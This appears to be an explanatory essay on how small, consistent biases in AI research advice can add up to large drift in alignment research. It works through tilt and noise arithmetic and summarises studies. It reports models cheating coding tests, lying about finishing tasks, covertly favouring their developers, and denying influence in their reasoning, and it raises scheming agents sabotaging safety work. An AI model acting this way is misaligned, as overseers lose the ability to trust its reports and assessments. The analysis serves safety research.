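# How small biases in many AI answers can add up across a research program

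## What does it mean for small biases in AI answers to add up?

Researchers now ask AI systems many small questions, such as which data to test on, what an odd result means, and which experiment to run next. An answer can be defensible and still slightly favour one side. If a research program uses hundreds of these answers and most favour the same side, the whole program may move a long way in that direction, even though a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any one of them. This can happen in any field that uses AI advice, but it is most serious in AI alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because alignment has few outside tests that would expose a mistake. A new drug eventually goes through a clinical trial, but a mistaken belief that a powerful AI system is safe may not face a comparable test until people are already using the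 system.

The basic unit here is the narrow answer, an AI system's reply to one limited research question about an experiment, an interpretation or a next step. The companies that build the models already rely on AI systems for a good deal of their research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents (AI systems that carry out many steps of work by themselves) completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude models also produced the ratings behind that figure, so a bias in the ratings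 would bias the figure too. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the level of automation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

People still make the larger decisions at both companies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the company's recent speed-up comes from their use of models as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But narrow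 answers add up when people consult an assistant all day and mostly take its advice.

### Four hundred questions about one training method

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method makes a language model less deceptive. Before the training, the model deceives the user in 40% of the team's test conversations. The team has agreed to adopt the method if it lowers that rate by at least 3 percentage points. Over several months, the team asks an AI system 400 narrow questions and follows its answers. Three examples follow.

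The team can run only one of two test sets. The older set consists of short conversations in which the model has a reason to lie about a fact. Other groups have used it, so the team could compare results with theirs. The newer set consists of long tasks that each end with the model reporting on its own work, which is closer to how people will use it. A competent researcher could recommend either. The older set favors the method because the training conversations were also short.

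In one transcript, the trained model tells a user that it has run the software tests but leaves out that two of them failed. The AI system could advise the team to score this as an incomplete report, since the statement is true and the user never asked for the results. It could equally advise the team to score it as deception, since the user will believe that the software works. Scoring it as incomplete makes the method look better.

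Then the deception rate falls in a small model, and the team has computing time for one more experiment. It could repeat the training on a larger model to see whether the effect holds. It could also write new prompts designed to elicit deception, in case the model has only learned to behave well in the kinds of conversation the test covers. Both are ordinary next steps, but choosing the larger model favors the method because the team would leave that unwelcome explanation untested for another month.

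These examples follow Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which divides research into deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. Anthropic's staff describe daily research there as "largely a chain of these next-step decisions", and they tested how well Claude makes them. They took 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had gone on a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than its users, because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly, but they do suggest why users might come to follow its advice. An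 adviser can win most such comparisons while the rest of its suggestions still err in the same direction.

*ForeSci* (2026), an evaluation of how well AI agents judge where AI research should go, includes a real case similar to the next-step question. One agent had to rank five research directions for a six-month window. Its ranking was plausible and its rationale traceable, but it ranked one direction lower for lacking good evaluation tools, when that lack was the field's bottleneck. *ForeSci* also found that agents sometimes treated evidence that a method works as evidence that it is the best thing to work on next, which is very close to the error that would lead the imagined team to choose the larger model.

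### Tilt, noise and drift

We can measure a reply's effect by how many percentage points it moves the team's final figure, the apparent fall in the deception rate. The effect is positive when the reply makes the method look better. Suppose that in each of the 400 questions the kinder reply adds 0.1 points to the apparent fall and the stricter reply takes 0.1 points off. For a question about the next experiment, the 0.1 is an average over the ways the experiment might turn out. Real questions would differ in weight, and their effects would not add so neatly, but this simple version is enough to define the terms.

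A question's acceptable range is the set of replies a competent reviewer would approve. Here there are two, the kinder reply and the stricter one.

Noise (σ) is the spread among the answers that competent, independent advisers would give to the same question. If half of them would choose the kinder reply and half the stricter one, the noise is 0.1 points, the standard deviation of the replies' effects.

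Tilt (ε) is the average amount by which answers lean in one direction, compared with an unbiased adviser. Suppose the AI system gives the kinder reply to 55 questions in every 100, where an unbiased adviser would give it to 50. If the kinder reply adds 0.1 points and the other subtracts 0.1, the average answer adds 0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.01 points, so the tilt is a tenth of the noise.

Drift is the total distance that many answers move the program in one direction. At an average of 0.01 points per answer, 400 answers produce a drift of 400 × 0.01 = 4 points. Counting the switched replies gives the same total. The AI system chooses the kinder reply 220 times where an unbiased adviser would choose it about 200 times, and each of the 20 switched replies adds 0.2 points.

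An unbiased adviser would not split the questions exactly 200 to 200 either. If the answers vary independently, the sum of 400 of them has a standard deviation of √400 × 0.1 = 2 points, so a method with no effect would seem to help a little in one project and harm a little in another. This noise makes any single project less reliable, but its errors fall on both sides, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of answers. Bias pushes every project the same way, so the drift it causes grows in proportion to the number of answers. After 4 answers, the noise comes to 0.2 points and the drift to 0.04, which nobody would notice. The two are equal at 100 answers, and at 400 the drift is twice the noise.

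The bias makes a large difference to the team's decision. If the method is useless, the apparent fall would reach the 3-point threshold by luck about 7% of the time with an unbiased adviser. With the biased system, it would reach the threshold about 71% of the time.

None of this makes the kinder reply a mistake. It is often the better one, and if the method works, honest answers will favour it more often than not. The bias is in how often the AI system chooses the kinder reply compared with an unbiased adviser, so it is a property of the 400 answers together and can't be detected from the transcript question alone. The bias also doesn't have to be intentional. An AI system that had picked up a mild preference for positive results from its training data would give the same 220 kind replies as one that wanted the method to succeed.

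### The argument and its premises

The general argument has four premises.

1. Many research questions have an acceptable range with more than one reply in it.
2. Within that range, the AI system's choices lean the same way.
3. The program's decisions rest on the sum of the answers.
4. Reviewers look at the answers singly.

If all four hold, a program can drift far enough to reverse a decision although every answer in it passed review.

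Premise 1, that a question can have a range of acceptable answers, is the easiest to accept, because sensible researchers often recommend different experiments. Other professions also allow a range of reasonable decisions, so it is worth asking how auditors, hospitals and courts find bias in decisions that each look reasonable.

Premise 2 matters far more. An AI system might favour the method when it recommends test sets and disfavour it when it reads transcripts, in which case its leanings would largely offset one another. Some leanings do have a known direction. For example, *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026) showed experimentally that language models' outputs shift systematically once the prompt reveals what the research is for. But establishing the premise requires measuring more broadly whether AI answers lean in a consistent direction, and by how much.

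Premise 3, that decisions rest on the sum, fails when one experiment settles the matter whatever the earlier answers were. The premise also leaves out the order of events. In the example, each reply adds 0.1 points and has no effect on the next question, but in a real project the choice of test set determines which transcripts there are to interpret. Testing the premise means asking when many small biases add up and when they cancel out, and what happens when each answer shapes the next question.

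Premise 4 describes the ordinary practice of per-answer review, in which someone checks each answer by itself and passes or rejects it. Even a careful expert may not sense the lean. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports research finding that warning people about a biased AI system does not make them better at avoiding its effects. Whether a reviewer who checks one answer at a time can detect the bias is partly a statistical question. The alternative is pooled review, which tests many answers together for a common lean. How much drift builds up before that test detects it is also partly a statistical question.

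Even if all four premises hold, researchers who know AI advice is unreliable can limit the damage by discounting it, but this does not remove the lean. Many researchers probably do have a large number of AI-generated results and update on them only a little, and one could argue that the main harm is then lost productivity. But discounting works against drift only when the team knows which way the answers lean. If the team simply halves every apparent improvement before believing it, the 4 points of drift shrink to 2, but a real improvement of 4 points also shrinks to 2, so the team can no more tell them apart than before.

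### The case from automated alignment research

The most developed argument of this kind comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does alignment research on the next. At the end of each round, people and agents produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developers deploy the new agent, and it helps assess its own successor.

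The difficulty comes from what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Unlike a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, a fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exact criteria for this. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Alignment has many of these because researchers cannot put a dangerous AI system into a high-stakes situation to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the proxies reveal about how the dangerous system would behave.

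One of the two ways errors can enter is an output-level failure, in which an agent gets a single piece of research wrong and reviewers miss it. Bowkis and colleagues cite fairly crude evidence for this. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished the task in 29% of samples. They concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. The claim that subtler ones will slip through on harder research tasks is a prediction, though a reasonable one.

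In an aggregation-level failure, each piece of research is correct within its stated uncertainty, but the pieces are combined incorrectly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, together they make scheming look unlikely. But they may all assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten is unreliable.

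Some invented numbers show how much a shared error can matter. Suppose the probability of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper reports a test that a non-scheming agent passes 80% of the time and a scheming agent passes 40% of the time. Ten passes, treated as independent, lower the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all the papers is false, in which case a scheming agent passes as often as a non-scheming one. The same ten passes then leave the probability of scheming at about 9%, roughly ninety times higher. The team's 400 answers could have the same problem because they all came from one model. Their shared error (ρ) is the correlation between the errors of different answers, and the noise in the team's example was 2 points only because ρ was zero.

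Human researchers make output-level and aggregation-level mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that the mistakes in AI research will be harder to find. Developers train the agents on human approval, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents also make alien mistakes, which a person would not make and reviewers do not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. The agents share weights, training processes and data, so their research is more correlated than that of separate human groups. A safety assessment may also draw on a much larger body of work when AI does the research, with more hidden connections and less reviewing time for each item. Finally, a solution for systems more capable than people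 may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

Of these, optimisation for approval is the most relevant to tilt. If the people who rate an AI system's research advice slightly prefer advice that leads to a positive result, training will push its replies towards that side of the acceptable range, and the same people will later find nothing to object to in them. This follows from the point Bowkis and colleagues make, though they do not say it themselves.

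In most sciences this would be tolerable, because later work corrects earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley and then special relativity forced them to give it up. Later work corrects mistakes less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test with confidence. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks the safe feedback this correction needs, because an overoptimistic assessment may come to light only when a misaligned system is deployed, and by then the harm may be irreversible. Researchers can still test their methods on models weaker than people, where mistakes do little harm, but nobody knows how far those lessons apply to stronger models.

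Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways the plan could fail: an agent that is already scheming could sabotage it, or the research could find no solution and everyone would know it. Both their case and the case of the 400 questions involve agents that mean no harm.

### How much of the cumulative argument is in the paper

The paper does not lay out the numbered argument in that form, but it contains parts of it, including premise 1 almost outright. Bowkis and colleagues observe that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls about details. In automated red teaming, for example, where agents try to provoke bad behaviour from a model, someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a transcript and how to present the results. They add that these calls affect larger judgements, such as whether an experiment is valid. In a footnote,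 they also list steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, as another important task that is hard to supervise, but they do not develop the point.

Bowkis and colleagues partly cover premises 3 and 4. They describe evidence being combined into one overall assessment, but their concern at that stage is correlated uncertainty, which leads to overconfidence even if the papers have no common lean. They also describe reviewers missing errors, but mostly because human judgement of the individual output is flawed. In the example of the 400 questions, the drift can get through even if the reviewer judges every answer correctly. Premise 2 is absent from their paper. They discuss systematic errors, but they do not claim that an AI system's choices among acceptable replies lean the same way, or estimate how large such a lean would be. The arithmetic of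 tilt and drift is also an addition to their argument.

No published work seems to combine the four premises for a research program, though the idea that small shifts add up is familiar elsewhere. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has remarked that a situation can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces". The Next Web (2026) reported on research into AI tools that polish people's social media posts, whose small edits may together shift public opinion. The essay *Implicit Futures* comes closest in form. It imagines a company-wide AI model whose bias changes how employees think by 0.04% a day, too little to notice in any conversation, and says this compounds to 100% over four years. The correct figure is about 79% with compounding, or 58% with simple addition. The larger weakness is that the essay assumes, without a measurement, that every day's shift goes the same way. The 4 points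 of drift in the example rest on the same assumption.

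## Do AI answers lean in a consistent direction, and by how much?

The team assumed in its example that the AI system gave the kinder reply 55 times in 100, and that this rate held across 400 questions of different kinds. To check these assumptions against a real model, a researcher needs many answers to the same question and some idea of what an unbiased adviser would have said, which nobody knows for most research questions.

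A counterfactual pair can reveal bias even when nobody knows the right answer. The researcher asks two versions of a question that differ only in one irrelevant detail, so any systematic difference between the two sets of answers must come from that detail. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) used this design to test whether language models' values affect answers that users want to be accurate. They define values as preferences that follow a general principle, such as favouring outcomes that are good for the world or favouring the company that made the model. They call the influence covert when a user who took the model's statements at face value would believe the answer was unbiased.

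For each version of a question, the researchers collected many answers, used another language model to extract the figure or choice, and compared the two distributions. This can show that a thousand answers lean in one direction, but not which of them the bias changed. It also detects only biases that depend on the detail changed between versions. If a model leaned equally toward optimistic answers in both versions, the difference would be zero.

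### Estimates that decide a bet

In the Donation Bet task, the user asks for an estimate of something nobody has counted, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user will give money to a good cause, and otherwise to a bad one. A second version of the prompt swaps the causes. Betley and colleagues set the threshold at the model's median answer when the prompt did not mention a bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. They used nine questions and collected 100 answers to each question for each version of the prompt, or 1,800 from each model.

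The bias score is twice the amount by which the share of answers on the good side exceeds one half. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, so about 90% of their answers led to the good donation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had the lowest score of the frontier models, 0.16, or 58% of answers. On the same scale, the AI system in the team's example scores 0.10.

Models' written reasoning shows how a lean can arise from steps that each look sensible. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate stayed below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 450 spots per giraffe, for a total of 54 million. It then tried 400, 350 and 300 spots, and settled on 36 million. All four figures are defensible, but the model stopped revising once the total fell below 40 million. A human analyst makes the same mistake by trying several reasonable ways of handling the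 data and stopping at the one that gives the hoped-for result. Across the nine questions, Claude Opus 4.7's estimates also rose during its reasoning when a high answer earned the good donation and fell when a low one did.

The bet is artificial, and most models wrote that it looked like an attempt to manipulate them. But the lean persisted when Betley and colleagues replaced the good cause with UNICEF, and when they moved the threshold to the 20th or 80th percentile of the model's ordinary answers. It mostly vanished when the bet was between two reputable charities, as one would expect if the models had no strong preference between them.

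### Leaning towards the model's own developer

Two other tasks are closer to questions that people actually ask. In AI Bubble, the user is thinking of investing in a named AI company and asks for the probability that the AI bubble will burst within five years. In AGI Tweet, the user shares a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, arguing that they will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The post tags an AI company, and the user asks for the probability that AGI will come from language models made by any company. The company named should make no difference to either answer.

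Betley and colleagues used prompts that named one of six companies or no company, each in three wordings. They collected 1,000 answers to each version, or 21,000 per model for each task. The table shows how many percentage points a model's average answer moved when the prompt named the model's own developer instead of one of the other five companies. A lean towards the developer appears as a negative number in AI Bubble and a positive one in AGI Tweet.

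| Model | AI Bubble | AGI Tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

All three Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, the GPT models did not lean towards OpenAI, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The AGI Tweet result is easier to interpret than the AI Bubble result because its question is explicitly about any company. In AI Bubble, a model could reasonably think the user is asking whether the named company is a good investment.

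The gaps varied considerably between wordings, which the averages don't show. In AGI Tweet, Opus 4.7's gap ranged from 1.4 to 6.0 points. Gemini's gap came mostly from one wording, where it reached 9.7 points against Google, while in another it was 0.4 points in Google's favor. The GPT models had small gaps that changed sign between wordings.

The importance of a 3.2-point gap depends on its size relative to the noise. The paper's confidence intervals imply that Opus 4.7's repeated answers to a single wording of AGI Tweet had a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 13 points, so the gap was about a third to a half of that spread. In the team's example, however, noise meant the disagreement among competent, independent advisers, and people probably disagree about AGI far more than one model's answers vary. If their forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap would be 0.16 of the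 noise, which is still more than the tenth assumed for the team.

### Choosing papers and grading answers

The Job Offer task is the closest to research assistance because the user asks for papers. The user has an interesting job at one company and an offer from another, with better pay and a small team to lead but duller work. They want to know whether research shows that interesting work matters most, and they ask only for relevant papers with two-sentence summaries. Betley and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from each model, 100 for each of the twelve ordered pairs of four companies. Another model then scored every summary from 0 (a clear argument for staying) to 100 (a clear argument for leaving).

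Every Claude model described the literature as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. OpenAI's models showed no such difference, and Gemini leaned slightly the other way. Claude Fable 5's use of one paper shows how the Claude bias worked. The paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job into a more meaningful one, which in this setting is a reason to take the offer. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also scored 60 on average in the first case and 53 in the second. A reviewer who read only one answer would either find a relevant paper with a defensible summary or not notice that the paper was missing.

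Researchers also use models to grade other models' output, as Betley and colleagues did throughout their study. In their Agentic Grading task, an agent received a file of ten questions with four answers each and had to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An unbiased grader would therefore choose each label 25% of the time. Each agent graded 2,500 everyday questions and 2,500 mathematical proofs.

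On the proofs, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7) chose the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. Codex (OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4) preferred the GPT-4o label to the Opus 3 label on the everyday questions but treated them equally on the proofs. Both agents also favoured the labels of more capable models, so some of their apparent preference for their own company's models could come from judging those models to be better. But when Betley and colleagues asked for capability ratings directly, the ratings did not match the choices between Opus 3 and GPT-4o.

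They then told the agents to load only the columns appropriate for a fair assessment, which removed the label bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A stricter instruction, to load only the question and answer columns, removed it in both. The stricter instruction works by keeping the labels from the grader, which researchers can do only when they already know what might bias the grader.

A neutral result on one task is weak evidence that a model will be neutral on another. The GPT models were neutral on most of the company questions, but GPT-5.5 was biased in a task called Choosing Activities, where the user asks the model to pick at random between two leisure activities. Betley and colleagues ran 10,000 pairings for each model and setting, and compared the choices with scores the model had given the activities in a separate conversation. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's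 score and how often the model chose it was 0.82. Access to the current time, which the model could have used as a source of randomness, reduced the correlation only to 0.53, because the model often decided how to turn the time into a choice after seeing it. A coin-flipping tool reduced it to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which had shown bias on the company questions, showed none here at their highest reasoning setting.

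### How often the models disclosed the influence

Betley and colleagues had another model classify each piece of reasoning by whether it admitted a bias, mentioned a possible one, left it out or denied it. They could not tell which individual answers were biased, so they estimated from the distributions how many must have been. They then counted that many of the answers with the most candid reasoning as the biased ones, so the results are a lower bound on how much the models concealed.

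Even on this generous count, a large share of the Claude models' bias in the Donation Bet came from answers where the model denied in its reasoning that it was influenced. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good donation. For all of these models, the final answers mostly didn't mention any influence, and many users read only the final answer.

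In AI Bubble, Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest without stating whether it had affected the estimate, and in AGI Tweet they mostly did not mention one. In Job Offer, most models raised a possible bias in less than 1% of answers. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, mentioning a conflict of interest in its reasoning 57.6% of the time when the offer came from Anthropic but only 5.1% when Anthropic was the current employer. In Agentic Grading, neither agent ever mentioned a possible bias or the use of labels in its messages to the user. A notice about a conflict of interest is better than none, but a team that saw one on every answer would still not know how much bias to correct for.

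The study has limits that matter for research advice. Betley and colleagues created all the tasks themselves and developed most of them by testing Claude models, so they partly selected questions on which Claude leans. They warn against using the results to rank companies. They describe the effects as often small, did not test high-stakes work, and generally found less bias in newer models. When a model shows no bias, they cannot tell whether it has no preference or keeps its preference out of its answers. The results show that leans exist and that users would rarely see them, but the tasks are not a representative sample of the questions people ask.

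### Bad news about the developer

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, reduced the problem of selection by registering their hypotheses and method before running the main experiment. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates that ranged from plainly requesting a summary to asking whether the user should boycott the company. Judge models rated each response from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, and the response's score was the average of the three ratings.

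Some models are kinder than others about everything, and some stories are worse than others. To separate these differences from loyalty, Finke and Casper fitted an equation to the scores:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + template + θ × c + error

The value of c is ½ when the story is about the model's own developer and −½ when it is not. The partiality θ is therefore the extra favour a company's models show to that company after the other terms account for factors such as general kindness and the severity of the story. A value of 1 would mean the models were always entirely favourable about their own company and entirely unfavourable about the others, and 0 would mean no partiality.

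| Developer | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies, and there is none for the other three. On the judges' 1-to-5 scale, OpenAI's figure amounts to about 0.14 of a point and xAI's to about 0.6. Nobody would notice a difference of 0.14 in a conversation, and Finke and Casper point out that finding an effect that small takes a medium or large statistical test.

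A keyword search of the transcripts suggests one way the lean arises. Responses from Anthropic's models expressed doubt that a story was real 22% of the time when the story was about Anthropic, against 9% when it was about another company. Such doubt is often sensible when a story is unfamiliar, especially if it broke after the model's training data ended, so a reviewer would pass most of these responses. When Finke and Casper corrected for the models' knowledge cutoffs, the partiality estimates hardly changed. They also found no sign that the judge models favoured their own developers.

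Their main reservation is that models may recognise a test and behave differently. This could explain why the newest models from the four partial companies were the least partial, though newer models may simply be fairer. The experiment also included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba. It does not show whether the companies intended the partiality, introduced it accidentally through their training data, or saw it arise some other way, but the cause makes no difference to drift.

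GPT-5.5 had a partiality of 0.031 here, although it was neutral in AI Bubble and AGI Tweet. Either result alone would give a misleading picture of the model. Together, the two studies support premise 2 (that the AI system's choices within the acceptable range lean the same way) only for questions where the developer's reputation or some other value is at stake. Such questions arise in alignment research because researchers at an AI company are usually asking whether the company's own model is safe, and they increasingly use the company's models to help answer.

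### Evidence that most error is noise

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide the best evidence on the other side. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail consistently, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, or erratically. Their method was to put the same question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

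Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. On a multiple-choice question, a model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while a model whose answers vary among the options has mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues calculated the share of total error that came from variance. The share is 0 when all the error is bias and 1 when all of it is variance.

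They tested the models on difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, questions about AI risk, and real software bugs that the models had to fix. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. All date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

In every task, the variance share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because models reason for longer about harder questions. But even among answers to the same question, those with longer reasoning than the median were more scattered, although about as accurate. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a mathematical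 procedure that minimises a function, and found that increasing the models' size reduced bias faster than variance. They expect the failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

If research advice behaved this way, the team's AI system would make plenty of mistakes, but they would fall on both sides and cause little drift. The finding may not carry over, though, because measuring bias required tasks with correct answers, and many questions in alignment research have no agreed answer. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks involved no meaningful gap between the goal used in training and the goal the developers intended. Where there is such a gap, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. Training on human approval, which Bowkis and colleagues see as a source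 of hard-to-find mistakes, could create such a gap.

Their bias is also different from tilt, because they measure it separately for each question and square it, which removes its direction. A model that was too optimistic about one experiment and too pessimistic about the next would have a large bias on both and no tilt. A model with a tiny bias in the same direction on every question would have a tilt, but its errors would look like almost pure noise.

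### Why a small share of bias is enough

The AI system in the team's example is a model of this kind. On average, each of its answers added 0.01 points to the apparent fall in deception, so its bias² was 0.0001, while the variance of its answers was about 0.01. Bias therefore made up about 1% of the expected squared error in a single answer.

For a sum of answers the proportions change, because drift grows in proportion to the number of answers and independent noise only with its square root. In a sum of N answers, the share of bias in the total squared error is

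N(ε/σ)² / (1 + N(ε/σ)²)

where ε/σ is the tilt divided by the noise, here 0.1. Bias accounts for about 9% of the error in a sum of 10 answers and 80% at 400. The same AI system is therefore almost entirely erratic when someone tests it one answer at a time, and mostly biased in its effect on the project.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a set of science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, but bias did not change.

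A team might ask each question several times to get a more reliable answer, but this can make a consistent lean worse, because repetition reduces the random variation in the answers without reducing the lean. Suppose an AI system gives the kinder reply with a probability of 55% on every question. If the team asks each question 25 times and follows the majority, it will choose the kinder reply about 69% of the time.

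### The tilt of research advice

None of these three teams measured bias in ordinary research advice on alignment questions, such as which test set to use or how to score an ambiguous transcript. Betley and colleagues name research advice as a direction for future work, and suggest that a model might favour the experiments that are easiest to implement without errors. In their example, it might always recommend the larger model over new prompts that might expose a problem. In exploratory experiments, they also tested for a related effect, whether models would deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous capabilities because of their values, and could not find it in current models.

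Counterfactual pairs could measure part of the lean. A researcher could show an AI system the same transcript twice, labeled once as coming from the model before new training and once as coming from the model after it, and count how often the label changed the score. But this test wouldn't detect a general preference for easy experiments or positive results, because that preference would affect both versions equally. Measuring it requires independent experts to answer the same questions, with enough experts to establish how much competent people disagree.

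At the low end of what Betley and colleagues found, GPT-5.6 landed on the good side of the bet 58% of the time. If an AI system leaned that much across the team's 400 questions, the drift would be 6.4 points, more than twice the 3 points that the team needed to adopt the method. Experiments about giraffes, investments and job offers cannot show whether advice on alignment research leans that far, or at all.

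## When do many small biases add up, and when do they cancel out?

Suppose an AI system's research advice is biased by about as much as the team's example assumes. Whether the bias reverses the project's conclusion depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how closely people follow the advice.

### Drift against noise

In the team's example, each answer simply adds its effect to the total, and the drift overtakes the noise after 100 answers. In this additive model, N answers produce a drift of Nε and, if their errors are independent, noise of σ√N. The two are equal when

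N = (σ/ε)²

The table uses the example's tilt of 0.1σ, and its last column assumes that the noise in the sum follows a bell curve.

| Answers (N) | Drift (Nε) | Noise in the sum (σ√N) | Chance that the sum falls on the favoured side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1σ | σ | 54% |
| 100 | 10σ | 10σ | 84% |
| 400 | 40σ | 20σ | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1,000σ | 100σ | practically certain |

A weaker lean takes far more answers to exceed the noise, because N depends on the square of the ratio between the two. The 58% lean that GPT-5.6 showed in the donation bets equals 0.16σ, so it would exceed the noise after about 39 answers. For an adviser that gave the kinder reply 51% of the time, it would take 2,500 answers.

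More answers increase the drift only when they add influence over the result, as when a project runs for another year and makes more choices. If the team instead splits each of its 400 questions into two smaller ones with half the effect, it gets 800 answers, but the drift is still 800 × 0.005 = 4 points. The noise falls from 2 points to about 1.4, so it is less likely to hide the drift.

### Errors that the answers share

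The noise of 20σ at 400 answers holds only if the shared error ρ is zero. Otherwise, the variance of the sum (the square of its spread) contains σ² for each of the N answers and ρσ² for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

noise in the sum = σ√(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

When ρ is zero, the noise is σ√N again. When ρ is 0.05, a weak correlation, the noise at 400 answers is about 92σ. The effect is so large because 400 answers form 159,600 ordered pairs, and each pair adds a little.

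The noise rises from 2 points to about 9.2. Even if the adviser had no tilt, a useless method would then reach the 3-point threshold more than a third of the time, compared with about 7% when the errors are independent. With the 4 points of drift as well, it would reach the threshold a little over half the time.

For large N, the noise is close to Nσ√ρ, so it grows in proportion to the number of answers, just as the drift does. With these numbers, the drift stays below 0.45 times the noise however long the project runs. The project's result is still unreliable, because noise that grows this fast doesn't average out as answers are added.

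A team can't tell the two reasons apart within one program. Suppose a model has no bias on average across many projects, but its rate of kinder replies varies between projects, typically by about 11 percentage points either side of 50%. That variation alone produces a ρ of 0.05. The model's training data may happen to make it favor the kind of method tested in one project, so it gives the kinder reply 55% of the time there and 45% of the time on another project. A team that sees only the first project gets the same answers as it would from a model with a permanent 55% bias, and makes the same mistake.

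A shared error and a tilt look different only over many projects, where a shared error pushes some conclusions up and others down, while a tilt pushes them all the same way. In a field that makes thousands of similar decisions, shared errors may average out. Alignment may have only a few decisions that matter most, such as whether to release a particular system, so its shared errors may not average out.

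Shared errors have sources besides the agents' common weights and data. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases, that human reviewers have biases in common, and that research relies on common assumptions and methods, as in the ten papers. Switching to another model would address only the errors that come from the agents.

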